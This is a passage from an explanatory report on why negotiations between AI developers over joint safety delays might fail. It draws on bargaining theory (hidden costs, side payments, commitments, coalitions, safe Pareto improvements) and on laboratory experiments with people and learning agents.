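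Myerson and Satterthwaite worked out how much the parties lose when both valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the best procedure, they trade only if the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. One procedure that achieves this result has both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 asks for 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers 0.48, so they miss a sale worth 0.2. The parties complete about 56% of the worthwhile sales but get 84% of the possible gains, because the sales they miss are the less valuable ones.

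A safety agreement fits this model if A, the buyer, pays B, the seller, to delay a release. The theorem applies when the delay might be worth less to A than it costs B. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) likewise describes it as a result about trades whose gains are uncertain. If both sides know that the delay is worth at least 6 to A and costs B at most 5, a fixed price of 5.5 always works. The theorem may therefore not apply to developers who agree that a precaution is worthwhile, but it probably does apply to developers who disagree about the danger.

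The other conditions also fit AI developers imperfectly. The theorem does not cover the example above, in which B has only two possible costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case with two possible valuations on each side in which a fixed price works perfectly. The theorem also assumes a single indivisible object, whereas A and B can divide weeks. According to the textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, the economist Preston McAfee showed that the result can fail when quantities are continuous. Developers' costs are probably not independent either, because the developers compete for the same customers and chips. This can make efficient deals easier, because A can infer something about B's costs from its own.

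A government could remove the last two conditions by making participation compulsory or by paying a subsidy. The subsidy might have to be large. In the example with valuations between 0 and 1, it is 1/6, which equals the parties' entire expected gain from trading. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect some lost deals where developers dispute the value of a precaution, but a weak reason to expect safety agreements to fail in general.

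### Proving what a delay would cost

Verified disclosure addresses the problem directly. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that it is easier to prove the truth than a falsehood, and that a company can prove its costs by showing books audited by a reputable firm. If B can prove that its weekly cost is 2, A will ask for 5 weeks instead of 10 and B will accept. A's expected gain rises from 4 to 5.5.

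B gains nothing from disclosing its cost, because A still asks for the most that B will accept. B has a reason to disclose only if A first agrees to share the gains. Under an equal-cost rule, for example, a high-cost B would gain 2 from disclosure. A low-cost B would still prefer not to disclose, but if proof is cheap, A can infer from B's silence that its cost is low.

To show what a delay would cost, a developer might have to reveal its release plans, revenue forecasts and stock of chips, all of which would help a rival. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes the general problem that parties often have to share private information to reach an efficient outcome, but the recipients cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. A non-disclosure agreement helps only if the party that shared the information can detect a breach and is willing to sue. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating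 the AGI Race* (2026) raises a similar problem for AI companies, which would have to draw up a deal without revealing sensitive information before signing and then build their own system for checking compliance. It treats these difficulties as a reason such deals are rare and proposes an intermediary.

An intermediary could inspect B's books and tell A only whether the weekly cost is closer to 1 or 2. But books record past spending, and the cost of a future delay depends mostly on sales that have not happened yet. Even B's managers may disagree about that cost, so the intermediary could confirm B's calculations without being able to confirm that the estimate is right.

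Each side could also disclose its information only if the other commits to using it in an agreed way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites theoretical work in which such conditional disclosure sustains efficient outcomes. This requires commitments that both sides trust, which are rare among rivals.

### When developers cannot pay each other

Even if both sides know all the costs, they may have no way to pay each other. In the earlier example, where a week of waiting cost A 1.5 and B 1, they gained 8 in total when B did all the waiting and A paid B 6. Without payments, the Nash split gives them a total of 5.83. The total is 2.17 lower because A does some of the waiting, and each week costs A more than it would cost B.

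A ban on payments can also rule out every deal. Suppose a deal is worth 10 to each side and requires 12 weeks of waiting in total, which A and B can split. If each week of waiting costs A 3 and B 1.5, A will wait at most 3.33 weeks and B at most 6.67, so together they fall 2 weeks short. With payments, B could wait all 12 weeks at a cost of 18, and if A paid B 9, each would gain 1.

Antitrust law may block side payments between developers, since paying a rival to hold back a product looks much like paying it not to compete. A developer might also refuse to give a rival money that could be spent on chips.

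These calculations assume that one company's waiting can substitute for the other's. This is plausible if the company that waits spends the time on research that both can use, such as a fix for a flaw their models share. It is wrong if each model needs its own tests, because A's model then stays dangerous however long B waits. It is also wrong if B's model is too weak to be dangerous, because A would then be paying for a delay that makes nobody safer.

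Suppose each company has to test its own model for 6 weeks. If each week costs A 1.5 and B 1, A gains 1 and B gains 4, and no payment can reduce the total cost. A payment can still persuade a company to take part when it would otherwise refuse. If A's weekly cost were 2 instead, A would lose 2 by waiting, but B could pay A 3, leaving each with a gain of 1.

Companies that cannot pay each other might link the safety measure to another issue and trade concessions. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, suggests that standards bodies and similar forums could help AI developers do this, because they deal with several issues at once. For example, A might give B some spare chips if B waits all 12 weeks. If A loses 5 by giving up the chips, its net gain is 5, compared with 3.5 under the Nash split. B loses 2 by waiting, so it prefers this deal to the Nash split only if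 the chips are worth more than 4.33 to it.

Without side payments, linking issues therefore works only if one side happens to have something it can spare and the other values enough. Linking also gives the parties more to disagree about, and B may again be the only one who knows what the chips are worth to it. Figueroa gives labour contracts and patent negotiations as examples of settling several issues at once, but adds that money is central to most such deals.

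### Public demands that neither side can withdraw

Schelling argued that negotiators can gain by limiting their own choices. In his example, a buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes a binding bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, which is above his limit, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

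The tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and cannot undo it. Schelling pointed out that the seller might offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. In his less artificial examples, union leaders persuade their members that anything below a certain wage would be a defeat, and governments make public statements so that voters will punish any concession. A developer could do the same by promising investors a release date.

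If both sides do this, they can make a deal impossible, as A and B would if both fixed release dates 4 weeks away. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross in the post, each may be bound to terms that the other cannot accept.

Companies can usually go back on a public statement at some cost to their reputation. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) describes a 1982 model of this situation by the economist Vincent Crawford, in which each side knows only its own cost of backing down. Suppose that A and B have each demanded the draft under which they wait 4 weeks. Giving in is worth 2, minus the cost of backing down, so a side whose cost is above 2 would rather have no deal. If each side has a 30% chance of such a high cost, neither will give in in at least 9% of cases. They may fail to agree more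 often, because a side with a lower cost may also stand firm in the hope that the other will give in.

Crawford found that when high costs of backing down are unlikely, every equilibrium carries some chance of disagreement. This is probably because a public demand seems safe when the cost of backing down is usually low, so both sides make one, and occasionally both find it too costly to back down.

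Schelling noted that parties who fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, so that nobody stakes a public reputation on the result. Secrecy is awkward for AI developers because listed companies have to inform investors of important decisions, and regulators are suspicious of private talks between competitors. A developer can also reduce the risk of a stalemate on its own by making a modest demand, since the other side then loses less by giving in.

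### When one side expects to gain ground

Timing matters even if nobody has made a public promise. Suppose B is catching up and expects that in six months it could earn 4 without a deal. The surplus would then be 4 instead of 8, and an even split would leave B with 6 and A with 2. B therefore has little reason to accept an even split today, which would give it only 4.

If A shares this forecast, it can offer B 6 now and save them both six months. If A thinks B will still be behind, it will offer 4 and B will refuse. Companies that are each confident of taking the lead could keep rejecting terms for a long time.

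A shared forecast doesn't help if the deal has to last beyond the change in power. Suppose A and B are negotiating over two releases. A is ahead now and could rush out its model instead of making a deal, which would secure a lead worth 12 to A and leave B with nothing. Both would prefer an agreement in which B does all the waiting for the first release, then A waits 7 weeks and B waits 5 for the second, because A would gain 13 over the two releases and B would gain 3.

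By the second release, however, B will have caught up and could earn 7 without a deal. The agreement promises it only 5 for that release, so it would demand new terms. Only 8 is available at the second release and B would insist on at least 7, which leaves A at most 1 there and at most 11 across the two releases. A foresees this, so it rushes. B would gladly promise to keep the original terms, but A has no reason to believe it.

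Payments don't easily solve this problem. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft on technology races between states, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a leader that pays a laggard to stay out of the race. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop paying once it is so far ahead that the laggard is no longer a threat. The laggard expects this and refuses the deal at the start.

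Stafford and Trager propose that the leader share some of its discoveries instead. The laggard then stays close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep it. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries are able to build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that military alliances also contributed.

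In their model, sharing can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards of winning are high, sharing prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is far behind poses too little threat for the leader to want a deal, and one that is very close may prefer its chances in the race. The model also concerns states, whereas a company that shared its discoveries with a competitor would be giving away part of what it sells.

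Developers could instead agree early, before anyone knows who will lead. Torges makes this argument about keeping future AI systems built by different companies out of costly conflict with one another. The companies could design compatible systems or build one jointly, and either solution comes in versions that favour different companies. He compares their choice to the battle of the sexes game, but expects present-day developers to be too uncertain about the consequences to care much which version they get. If A and B were each equally likely to end up in either position, both drafts would be worth 4 to each of them, so neither would prefer one draft to the other.

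This advantage disappears as the facts emerge. Companies negotiating over their next release have a fairly good idea of who is ahead. An early agreement would also have to hold after one company discovers that it got the worse deal. Torges is confident of coordination only when one developer is clearly ahead, because the others then do best by adapting to its choice. When systems improve from one release to the next, he expects some developers to delay coordinating in the hope of better terms later.

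### More than two developers

With several developers, each can hope that the others will do the waiting. The standard model of this problem comes from work on environmental treaties. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so they last only while members want to stay. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* defines a single agreement as stable if it is profitable, no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability).

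In an invented example with five identical developers, each one that waits gives up 2.5 and produces a benefit of 1 for every developer, including itself. The members of an agreement wait only if they gain from doing so.

| Developers that wait | Gain to each that waits | Gain to each that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | – |

If all five have signed, any of them can do better by leaving. The other four will still wait, because each gains 1.5, and the one that left gets 4 instead of 2.5. Any of the remaining four then has the same incentive, since it would get 3 instead of 1.5 by leaving. Once three remain, none of them gains by leaving. If one did, the other two would lose by waiting, so they would stop waiting and the one that left would get nothing instead of 0.5.

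Three waiting developers produce a total gain of 7.5, or 60% of the 12.5 that all five could have achieved. With ten developers, the stable number is still three, and those three achieve only 30% of the possible gain. Barrett likewise found that self-enforcing agreements improve little on no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

Whether every party stays in an agreement depends on how much each loses by waiting, as well as on the number of parties. If each developer lost 4.5 by waiting, all five would stay, because if one left, the other four would stop waiting. But each would gain only 0.5 from the agreement. *A Theory of International Co-operation*, a later paper by Barrett, similarly concludes that a treaty among 200 or so countries can sustain full cooperation only when the gains are small. For some problems, even three countries are too many for full cooperation. Only a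 few companies train the most capable AI models, which helps but does not guarantee that all of them would join.

The model fixes how many developers will wait, but not which ones. In the example, each of the three that wait gains 0.5 and each of the other two gains 3, so every developer would rather be one of the two that don't wait. Five developers who understood this could hold out against one another, as A and B do over their drafts.

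The developers could try to prevent free riding by agreeing that nobody waits unless everybody does. A developer that left would then get nothing instead of 4. But the other four would still gain 1.5 each by waiting without it, so their threat not to wait may not be credible.

If safety really requires all five developers, the threat is credible, but each developer has a veto. Each then has a reason to sign last, because the last to sign can demand compensation from the other four, who together stand to gain 10.

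Developers could also ask less of each member of an agreement. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models agreements whose members cooperate only partially. In the model, such an agreement can attract many members and grow over time, but broad agreements are shallower and do not last as long as narrow ones. AI companies might therefore have to choose between a short waiting period that every developer accepts and a long one that only two or three accept.

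### Making a clash of demands less costly

The remedies so far are meant to bring the parties to a single arrangement. The parties could also accept that their demands may clash and agree in advance on a way to reduce the harm if they do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties would act that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they would have done without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to fight over territory, who could instead hold a lottery in which each party's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

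Suppose A and B each sign the draft they prefer, which normally leaves both with nothing. They could commit beforehand to wait 8 weeks each if this happens. They would wait 16 weeks in total, 4 more than necessary, but each would gain 2.

This fallback gives each side 2, the same as it would get under the draft it likes less, so a side that expects the other to insist gains nothing by insisting too. If the fallback instead had each side wait only 7 weeks and gain 3, A would never have a reason to accept B's draft, which gives it 2, and both sides would insist on their own drafts more often. Even a fallback worth 2 removes the fear of ending up with nothing, so A and B may give in less often than before.

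DiGiovanni and colleagues use the term "Pareto meet minimum" for the point where each party gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. They study players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program contains a demand and a list of acceptable fallbacks. If the demands clash, the programs compare their lists and choose an efficient option that appears on both. Each list can depend on the other program, because a fallback that is always listed might replace a better outcome.

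They prove that players can always add options that guarantee the Pareto meet minimum without expecting to do worse, provided they are sure the others will not respond by bargaining harder. The players do not have to agree on what is fair. However, nothing above that minimum is guaranteed, and players with some beliefs will fail to improve on it.

The value of this guarantee depends on the stakes. If A and B can choose any split of the 12 weeks, the worst efficient outcome for either is to wait all 12 alone. With a benefit of 10, the one who waits loses 2, so the guarantee is worse than no deal. With a benefit of 30, the one who waits gains 18. Both could then fall back on waiting 12 weeks each and together keep 36 of the 48 that an efficient deal would produce. The method is therefore most useful when the disaster is far worse than giving in. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually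 incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, make the same point about mutual destruction, which their strategies would avoid if both sides preferred surrender to annihilation.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Besides the assumption that nobody will bargain harder in response, Macé and colleagues list simultaneous commitments, perfect credibility and full knowledge of everyone's payoffs. AI companies cannot read each other's intentions the way programs can read each other's code, but they might come closer by leaving conditional contracts with a law firm. DiGiovanni and colleagues imagine countries doing something similar by passing climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass matching ones. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments the parties can verify only afterwards. These may suit companies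 better, since inspectors could confirm how long each one had waited. Macé and colleagues warn, however, that greater transparency can make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

A and B will also both reject an even split if each expects the other to give in, since each then thinks it would get more without one. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) look for commitments that both sides would welcome despite such conflicting expectations.

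They illustrate this with a version of the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each loses 9. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never concede by default, because it always does better by swerving.

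The players now commit to treat their choices as signals that determine their actions. If the first player signals "dare" and the second "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, leaving them with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar commitments raise the payoffs to 4 each if both signal "swerve" and cut the loss to 2 each if both signal "dare". Every payoff is half its old value plus 2.5, so each player has the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Both can accept the change even if each expects to win.

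When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, payments between the players made such improvements much more common and much more valuable. Companies that could not pay each other would lose much of this benefit. Another method has the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the game's outcome. It works in nearly every game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed, but it needs an outsider willing to bet on the result of the companies' negotiations.

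## Experiments with people and with AI agents

The models so far often allow several outcomes, from an immediate deal to a long and costly delay. Experiments show what people do in games like these. Most participants are students playing for small sums, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes agreement easier or harder than of how often companies would fail to agree.

### Sending a message before choosing

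In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) had pairs of players play the game that A and B face when each prefers a different draft. In some conditions, one or both players could first announce what they planned to do, without being bound by it. The payoffs in this line of experiments were 600 points for one player and 200 for the other, the same ratio as in A and B's two drafts.

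*A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) compares the results with those of a stag hunt that the same team ran.

| Messages before the choice | Battle of the sexes: pairs that matched | Stag hunt: pairs that reached the better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | almost none |
| One player sends one | 95% | 53% |
| Both send one | 55% | 90% |
| Both send three | 63% | – |

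Without messages, players in the battle of the sexes matched about 37.5% of the time, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. When only one of them could send a message, they nearly always matched on the sender's preferred outcome. The message was not binding, but a receiver who believed it did best by going along with it.

When both sent messages, they often announced conflicting plans. The economist Joseph Farrell had predicted something close to this. In his model, players treat the first pair of matching announcements as a deal and ignore any others. With A and B's payoffs, one round of announcements would raise their chance of agreement from 37.5% to about 49%. Extra rounds could never raise it above 50%, because neither side has much reason to give way early when it can still do so later.

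In the stag hunt, messages help more when both players send them, because each needs reassurance about the other. So if developers doubt one another, it should help for all of them to declare that they will wait. If they disagree about terms, such declarations may achieve little, and they might do better if one developer made a proposal and the others made none. Cooper and colleagues decided who could send a message in their experiment, but nobody can stop a rival developer from publishing its own proposal, so companies are probably closer to the condition in which both players send messages.

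Promises to cooperate can also fail to reassure the other side. Crawford describes an experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton that used a version of the stag hunt in which each player gained if the other cooperated, whether or not they cooperated themselves. Players promised to cooperate as often as in the original game, but their partners were much less likely to believe them. Competing developers are in a similar position, since each would like its rivals to wait even if it plans to release.

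Small signs that one side has priority can also settle who gives way. In a 1993 experiment by Cooper's team, pairs who could not exchange messages matched on the first player's preferred option 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when both players knew that the first player had already chosen, even though the second player could not see the choice. It rose to 63% when the first player had an extra option that was worse than either match. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, suggest that these changes worked by making the first player stand out. A developer that everyone regards as the leader, or that hosts the talks, might gain a similar advantage in negotiating the terms.

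An outsider can also help players coordinate by suggesting an outcome. In a game with three equally good and fair outcomes, Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio publicly suggested one of them. Crawford reports that players then coordinated 98% of the time, compared with 40% without a suggestion. When the suggested outcome was unfair, the rate was only 16%. A government or standards body could therefore help developers agree by recommending terms they consider fair, even if it can't enforce them. Developers whose costs differ may disagree about which terms are fair.

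In all these games, a mismatch ended the bargaining, whereas companies can keep talking after one. The experiments therefore probably overstate how often companies would fail to agree. They are more useful as evidence about who gets the better terms.

### How unequal payoffs weaken an obvious choice

Players who can't communicate may still choose the same option because it stands out, rather than because it gives them a better outcome. Schelling called such an option a focal point. He imagined two army commanders who both stop at a river without having agreed to, even if this leaves one with less land than the other.

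Focal points work well when the players don't care which option they match on. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked students to choose between two Chicago skyscrapers, imagining that they would be paid if a partner chose the same one. When a match was worth $100 to both, 90% of 60 students chose the Sears Tower, so two students picked at random would match 82% of the time. In another version, a match at one building would pay one player $101 and the other $100, and a match at the other building would reverse those amounts. Only 60% of 99 students then chose the Sears Tower, so a match was little more likely than if both players had tossed a coin.

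The $100 was imaginary, but games with real money gave similar results. Isoni and colleagues describe a version in which players chose between options labelled X and Y. In the unequal games, if both players chose the same option, one got $5 and the other got more. Which player got more depended on the option they chose.

| What a match paid | Chance that two players matched |
|---|---|
| $5 each | 64% |
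| $5 and $5.10 | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 47% |

A 10-cent difference was enough to make players do worse than if both had tossed coins. When the higher payoff was $5.10, players who earned more from X chose it less often than their partners did, perhaps because they expected their partners to insist on Y. When it was $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more.

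Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the stakes in similar games, using payoffs a tenth as large and three times as large. Players matched more often at higher stakes when the payoffs were equal, but the stakes made no difference when the payoffs were unequal. Even the largest of these sums was trivial next to the cost of delaying a model, so the experiment is only weak evidence about companies. Still, it counts against assuming that high stakes will lead developers to find an obvious split.

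An equal split can stand out even when the players' positions differ. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and co-authors, two players needed four aces between them to earn £10. Each player received four cards from a pack of aces and twos, then named the share they wanted. They got the money only if their demands added up to £10 or less. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, a second plausible rule was to divide the money in proportion to the aces each contributed.

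| Aces held | Asked for £5 | Asked for a share in proportion to aces |
|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) |

Another 24% of the players with three aces asked for £6, a compromise between the two rules. Players with the stronger claim were generally cautious, and many with the weaker claim gave up part of an equal share.

AI developers could face the same choice if a standards body had to decide whether to charge them equal fees or fees based on revenue. The experiment suggests that some developers would support equal fees even though they would pay less under revenue-based ones. But the players had just received their aces by chance. A company that has spent years building its position may well press its claim harder than they did.

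The appeal of equal payoffs can even stop people from choosing an option that harms nobody. Isoni and colleagues report a game in which two players who made matching choices received either 7 and 6 or 6 and 6. The first option was better for one player and no worse for the other, but only 60% chose it.

### Bargaining when the players know each other's payoffs

In experiments by the economist Alvin Roth and his co-authors, two players had a fixed time to agree on how to divide 100 points, and they could exchange messages and offers. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own money prize. The two prizes could differ, and both players got nothing if they failed to agree.

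Suppose A's prize is $20 and B's is $5. If they take 50 points each, A can expect $10 on average and B only $2.50. To expect equal amounts, A has to take 20 points and B 80, which gives each of them $4 on average. Equal chances and equal expected money are both easy to defend, but they lead to very different splits of the points.

Nash's rule gives each player 50 points whatever the prizes are, because Nash required the result to be independent of scale. Roth and Malouf found in 1979 that players often agreed on 50 points each when they knew only their own prizes. When they knew both prizes, they often agreed on a split that equalised their expected earnings instead.

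In a 1982 experiment summarised by Isoni and colleagues, Roth and Murnighan varied which players knew both prizes. When the player with the smaller prize did not know both, agreements were close to 50 points each. When that player did, agreements moved towards equal earnings. This makes sense because the player with the smaller prize gains from equal earnings but can't demand them without knowing the other prize. When equal points and equal earnings both had some appeal, the players tended to compromise between them.

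Roth and Murnighan's result suggests that using audited accounts to prove costs could replace a disagreement over facts with one over fairness. If A and B don't know each other's weekly costs, six weeks each may look like the only fair split. Once they know, the company with the higher weekly cost can argue that they should bear equal costs instead. However, the players' compromises suggest that disagreements over fairness are easier to settle than disagreements over facts.

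The unit of measurement also matters. In a 1981 experiment, Roth and his co-authors expressed the prizes in chips and did not tell players what the other side's chips were worth in money. The players tended to equalise expected earnings in chips. Developers could measure a waiting period in weeks, dollars or percentages of revenue, and the unit they use in the talks may influence which split looks equal.

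Crawford notes that free discussion in Roth's experiments mostly led players to focus on one or two ideas of fairness that they had enough information to apply. This narrowed the range of demands, but players could still disagree about which idea to follow.

People also turn down profitable offers that they find unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept almost any offer. According to Isoni and colleagues, offers often average 40–50% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

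In the models with hidden costs, A could ask a low-cost B to wait 10 weeks, which leaves B with no gain. Most people would probably refuse such an offer. Company managers answer to shareholders, so they may be more willing to accept a small profit, but they also have to consider what the other side will expect of them next time.

### Honesty about hidden costs

Players in experiments are often more honest than the models with hidden costs assume, where each side lies whenever lying benefits it. Valley and co-authors let buyers and sellers who knew only their own valuations talk before trading, either in writing or face to face. Crawford reports that the players often settled on a single price or split the difference, and that they revealed enough to do better than Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem allows for self-interested parties.

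Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a battle of the sexes in which each player had private information about their own payoffs. About 80% of players reported it truthfully. Players again earned more when only one of them could speak than when both could.

An experiment by Palfrey and Rosenthal is closer to a joint safety measure. Three players each knew only their own cost of contributing to something that would benefit all of them. They made simultaneous, non-binding announcements about whether they would contribute, and then decided. According to Crawford, the groups were very successful at coordinating their contributions and had some success in getting the players with the lowest costs to contribute, although those players had a reason to hide their low costs.

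These results make the models look too pessimistic about talks between individuals, but they may apply less to companies. A negotiator who overstates the cost of a delay is protecting colleagues and investors, and can often choose a high estimate without telling an outright lie. Crawford also cites evidence that people reveal less as their interests diverge.

### Agreements at the last moment

In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) looked at when players reached agreement in several such experiments with a fixed time limit. Many agreements came in the last few seconds, and their timing varied much less between experiments than the terms of the agreements did.

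In a war of attrition with a deadline, holding out is most dangerous at the last moment. The players in these experiments lost almost nothing by waiting until then. Some pairs ran out of time, even though any agreement would have given both players a chance of a prize.

Schelling argued that a deadline makes focal points important even when the parties can talk. Just before time runs out, each side has to make a final choice without hearing the other's reply. Both can foresee this, so an arrangement that would stand out if they couldn't talk should influence the talks from the start. If he was right, the games without communication are more relevant to negotiations than they seem.

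In the laboratory, the experimenter enforces the deadline, but developers can extend one they set themselves. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round took little notice of their own deadlines. A planned release date might work better if moving it is costly. But developers who left everything to the last week would still need to draft the text and get it approved, whereas the players in the laboratory had only one number to agree on, which they could do in seconds.

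### Self-serving judgements of fairness

Two people can read the same evidence and each honestly conclude that it favours their own side. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, tested this with a lawsuit based on a real case in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students received the same case materials, and one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They had half an hour to agree on a payment and lost money to legal fees as time passed. If they failed, a real judge's decision set the amount and both paid further fees. The students kept a small fraction of the sums in the case in real money.

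Before negotiating, each student privately guessed what the judge had awarded and said what a fair settlement would be. Students playing the motorcyclist gave higher figures than those playing the driver, although both groups had an incentive to guess accurately.

When students learned their role before reading the materials, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, so the difference probably came from how they read the evidence. People who already know which side they are on seem to give more weight to the facts that help them.

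Bargaining can fail for this reason even when neither side has private information or is bluffing. The problem is also hard for AI developers to avoid, because each already knows its role. A developer with a large lead will read the evidence about waiting periods knowing that it may have to wait longest. Developers who made an agreement before anyone knew who would lead would be in a position closer to that of the students who learned their role late.

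The students were not professional negotiators, but experienced negotiators may be biased too. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, who negotiate over pay, to list districts comparable to their own. Union presidents listed districts with higher salaries than school board presidents did, and strikes were more common where the two lists differed more. This was a survey, so something else about those districts could explain the strikes.

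Telling people about the bias does little, but asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiate worked well in the laboratory. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), only 4% of the student pairs given this instruction failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Developers could easily do the same by having each company write down the best argument against its own preferred split. A company's lawyers and advisers might help with this, or they might supply more arguments for its own side.

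### Paying to avoid a shared loss

In some experiments on climate policy, as in the example of A and B, only the total that the players contribute matters for safety.

In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), Milinski and colleagues put students in groups of six and gave each of them €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. The students could see one another's payments but could not talk. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, everyone risked losing all the money they had left. Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk.

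An equal split would have cost each student €20. The two middle columns below show what a student could keep after paying that share and what the same student could expect if nobody paid.

| Risk of losing everything | Kept if all pay €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

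Groups reached the target much more often when the risk was greater. But at a risk of 10%, the students were better off missing the target, and at 50% they had nothing to gain on average from reaching it. Those groups had no surplus to divide, so their failure is not evidence of a bargaining problem. Developers who think a disaster unlikely may also see no surplus to divide.

In the groups facing a 90% risk, each student stood to gain €16 from an equal split, yet half of the groups failed, most of them narrowly. Students may have held back in the hope that others would pay the last few euros, or they may have doubted that others would pay their share. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a large common gain and an obvious equal split are not always enough to get a group to raise the money.

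Tavoni and colleagues (2011) gave some players a worse starting position in *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*. They used groups of six, the same target and a 50% risk, but fixed the payments in the first three rounds. In the equal groups, every student paid €2 a round and was left with €34. In the unequal groups, three students paid €4 a round and were left with €28, while the other three paid nothing and still had €40. Every group's account held €36 after the third round. In half of the groups, students could also make non-binding announcements of how much they meant to pay in total.

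| | Groups without pledges that reached €120 | Groups with pledges that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal start | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal start | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

After the third round, each group still had to raise €84. In both kinds of group, raising it was worth €18 more to the group as a whole than paying nothing further. When students started out equal, the obvious solution was for each to pay €14 more and gain €3 on average.

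With an unequal start, there were two obvious solutions. If everyone paid €14 more, each rich student would gain €6 and the poor students would gain nothing. If everyone paid the same amount over the whole game, the rich would pay €20 more and the poor €8 more, so each poor student would gain €6 and the rich students would gain nothing. Inequality left the total gain unchanged but gave rich and poor students different rules to defend.

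Groups that succeeded tended to even out the difference between rich and poor members over the game, and their rich members signalled early that they would pay more. Pledges seem to have helped most where the start was unequal, though with ten groups in each condition, chance could explain some of the differences between conditions. In the battle of the sexes, letting both players announce their plans helped only a little. Pledges may have worked better in Tavoni's groups because the students had several rounds in which to show that they meant them.

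For AI developers, the closest equivalent would be for a leading company to accept more than its share of waiting at the start and say so publicly. However, the students all knew the exact risk and target, while developers dispute both. A company that thinks eight weeks would be enough has a defensible reason to stop waiting early.

### AI agents that learned different rules

Experiments with people are relevant to how AI companies bargain, because people negotiate for the companies. Tests of AI agents as bargainers show how AI systems deal with one another when they act for different owners. This matters for a joint safety measure mainly if developers let AI agents negotiate or draft its terms.

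An early study by Stastny and colleagues used small learning programs, which could not explain themselves or discuss terms. In one game, two agents repeatedly chose between actions. If both chose the same action, they received either 4 and 1, which is the larger total, or 2 and 2, which is more equal. Some agents learned to maximise the total and others to limit inequality. If one of each kind played together, they would keep choosing different actions and both would earn nothing.

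Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for cases where agents follow different principles for choosing among outcomes that would benefit both. They paired agents that had been trained separately, as two companies' products would be. In games with only one cooperative outcome, such as the prisoner's dilemma, these pairs usually cooperated. In games with several, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse.

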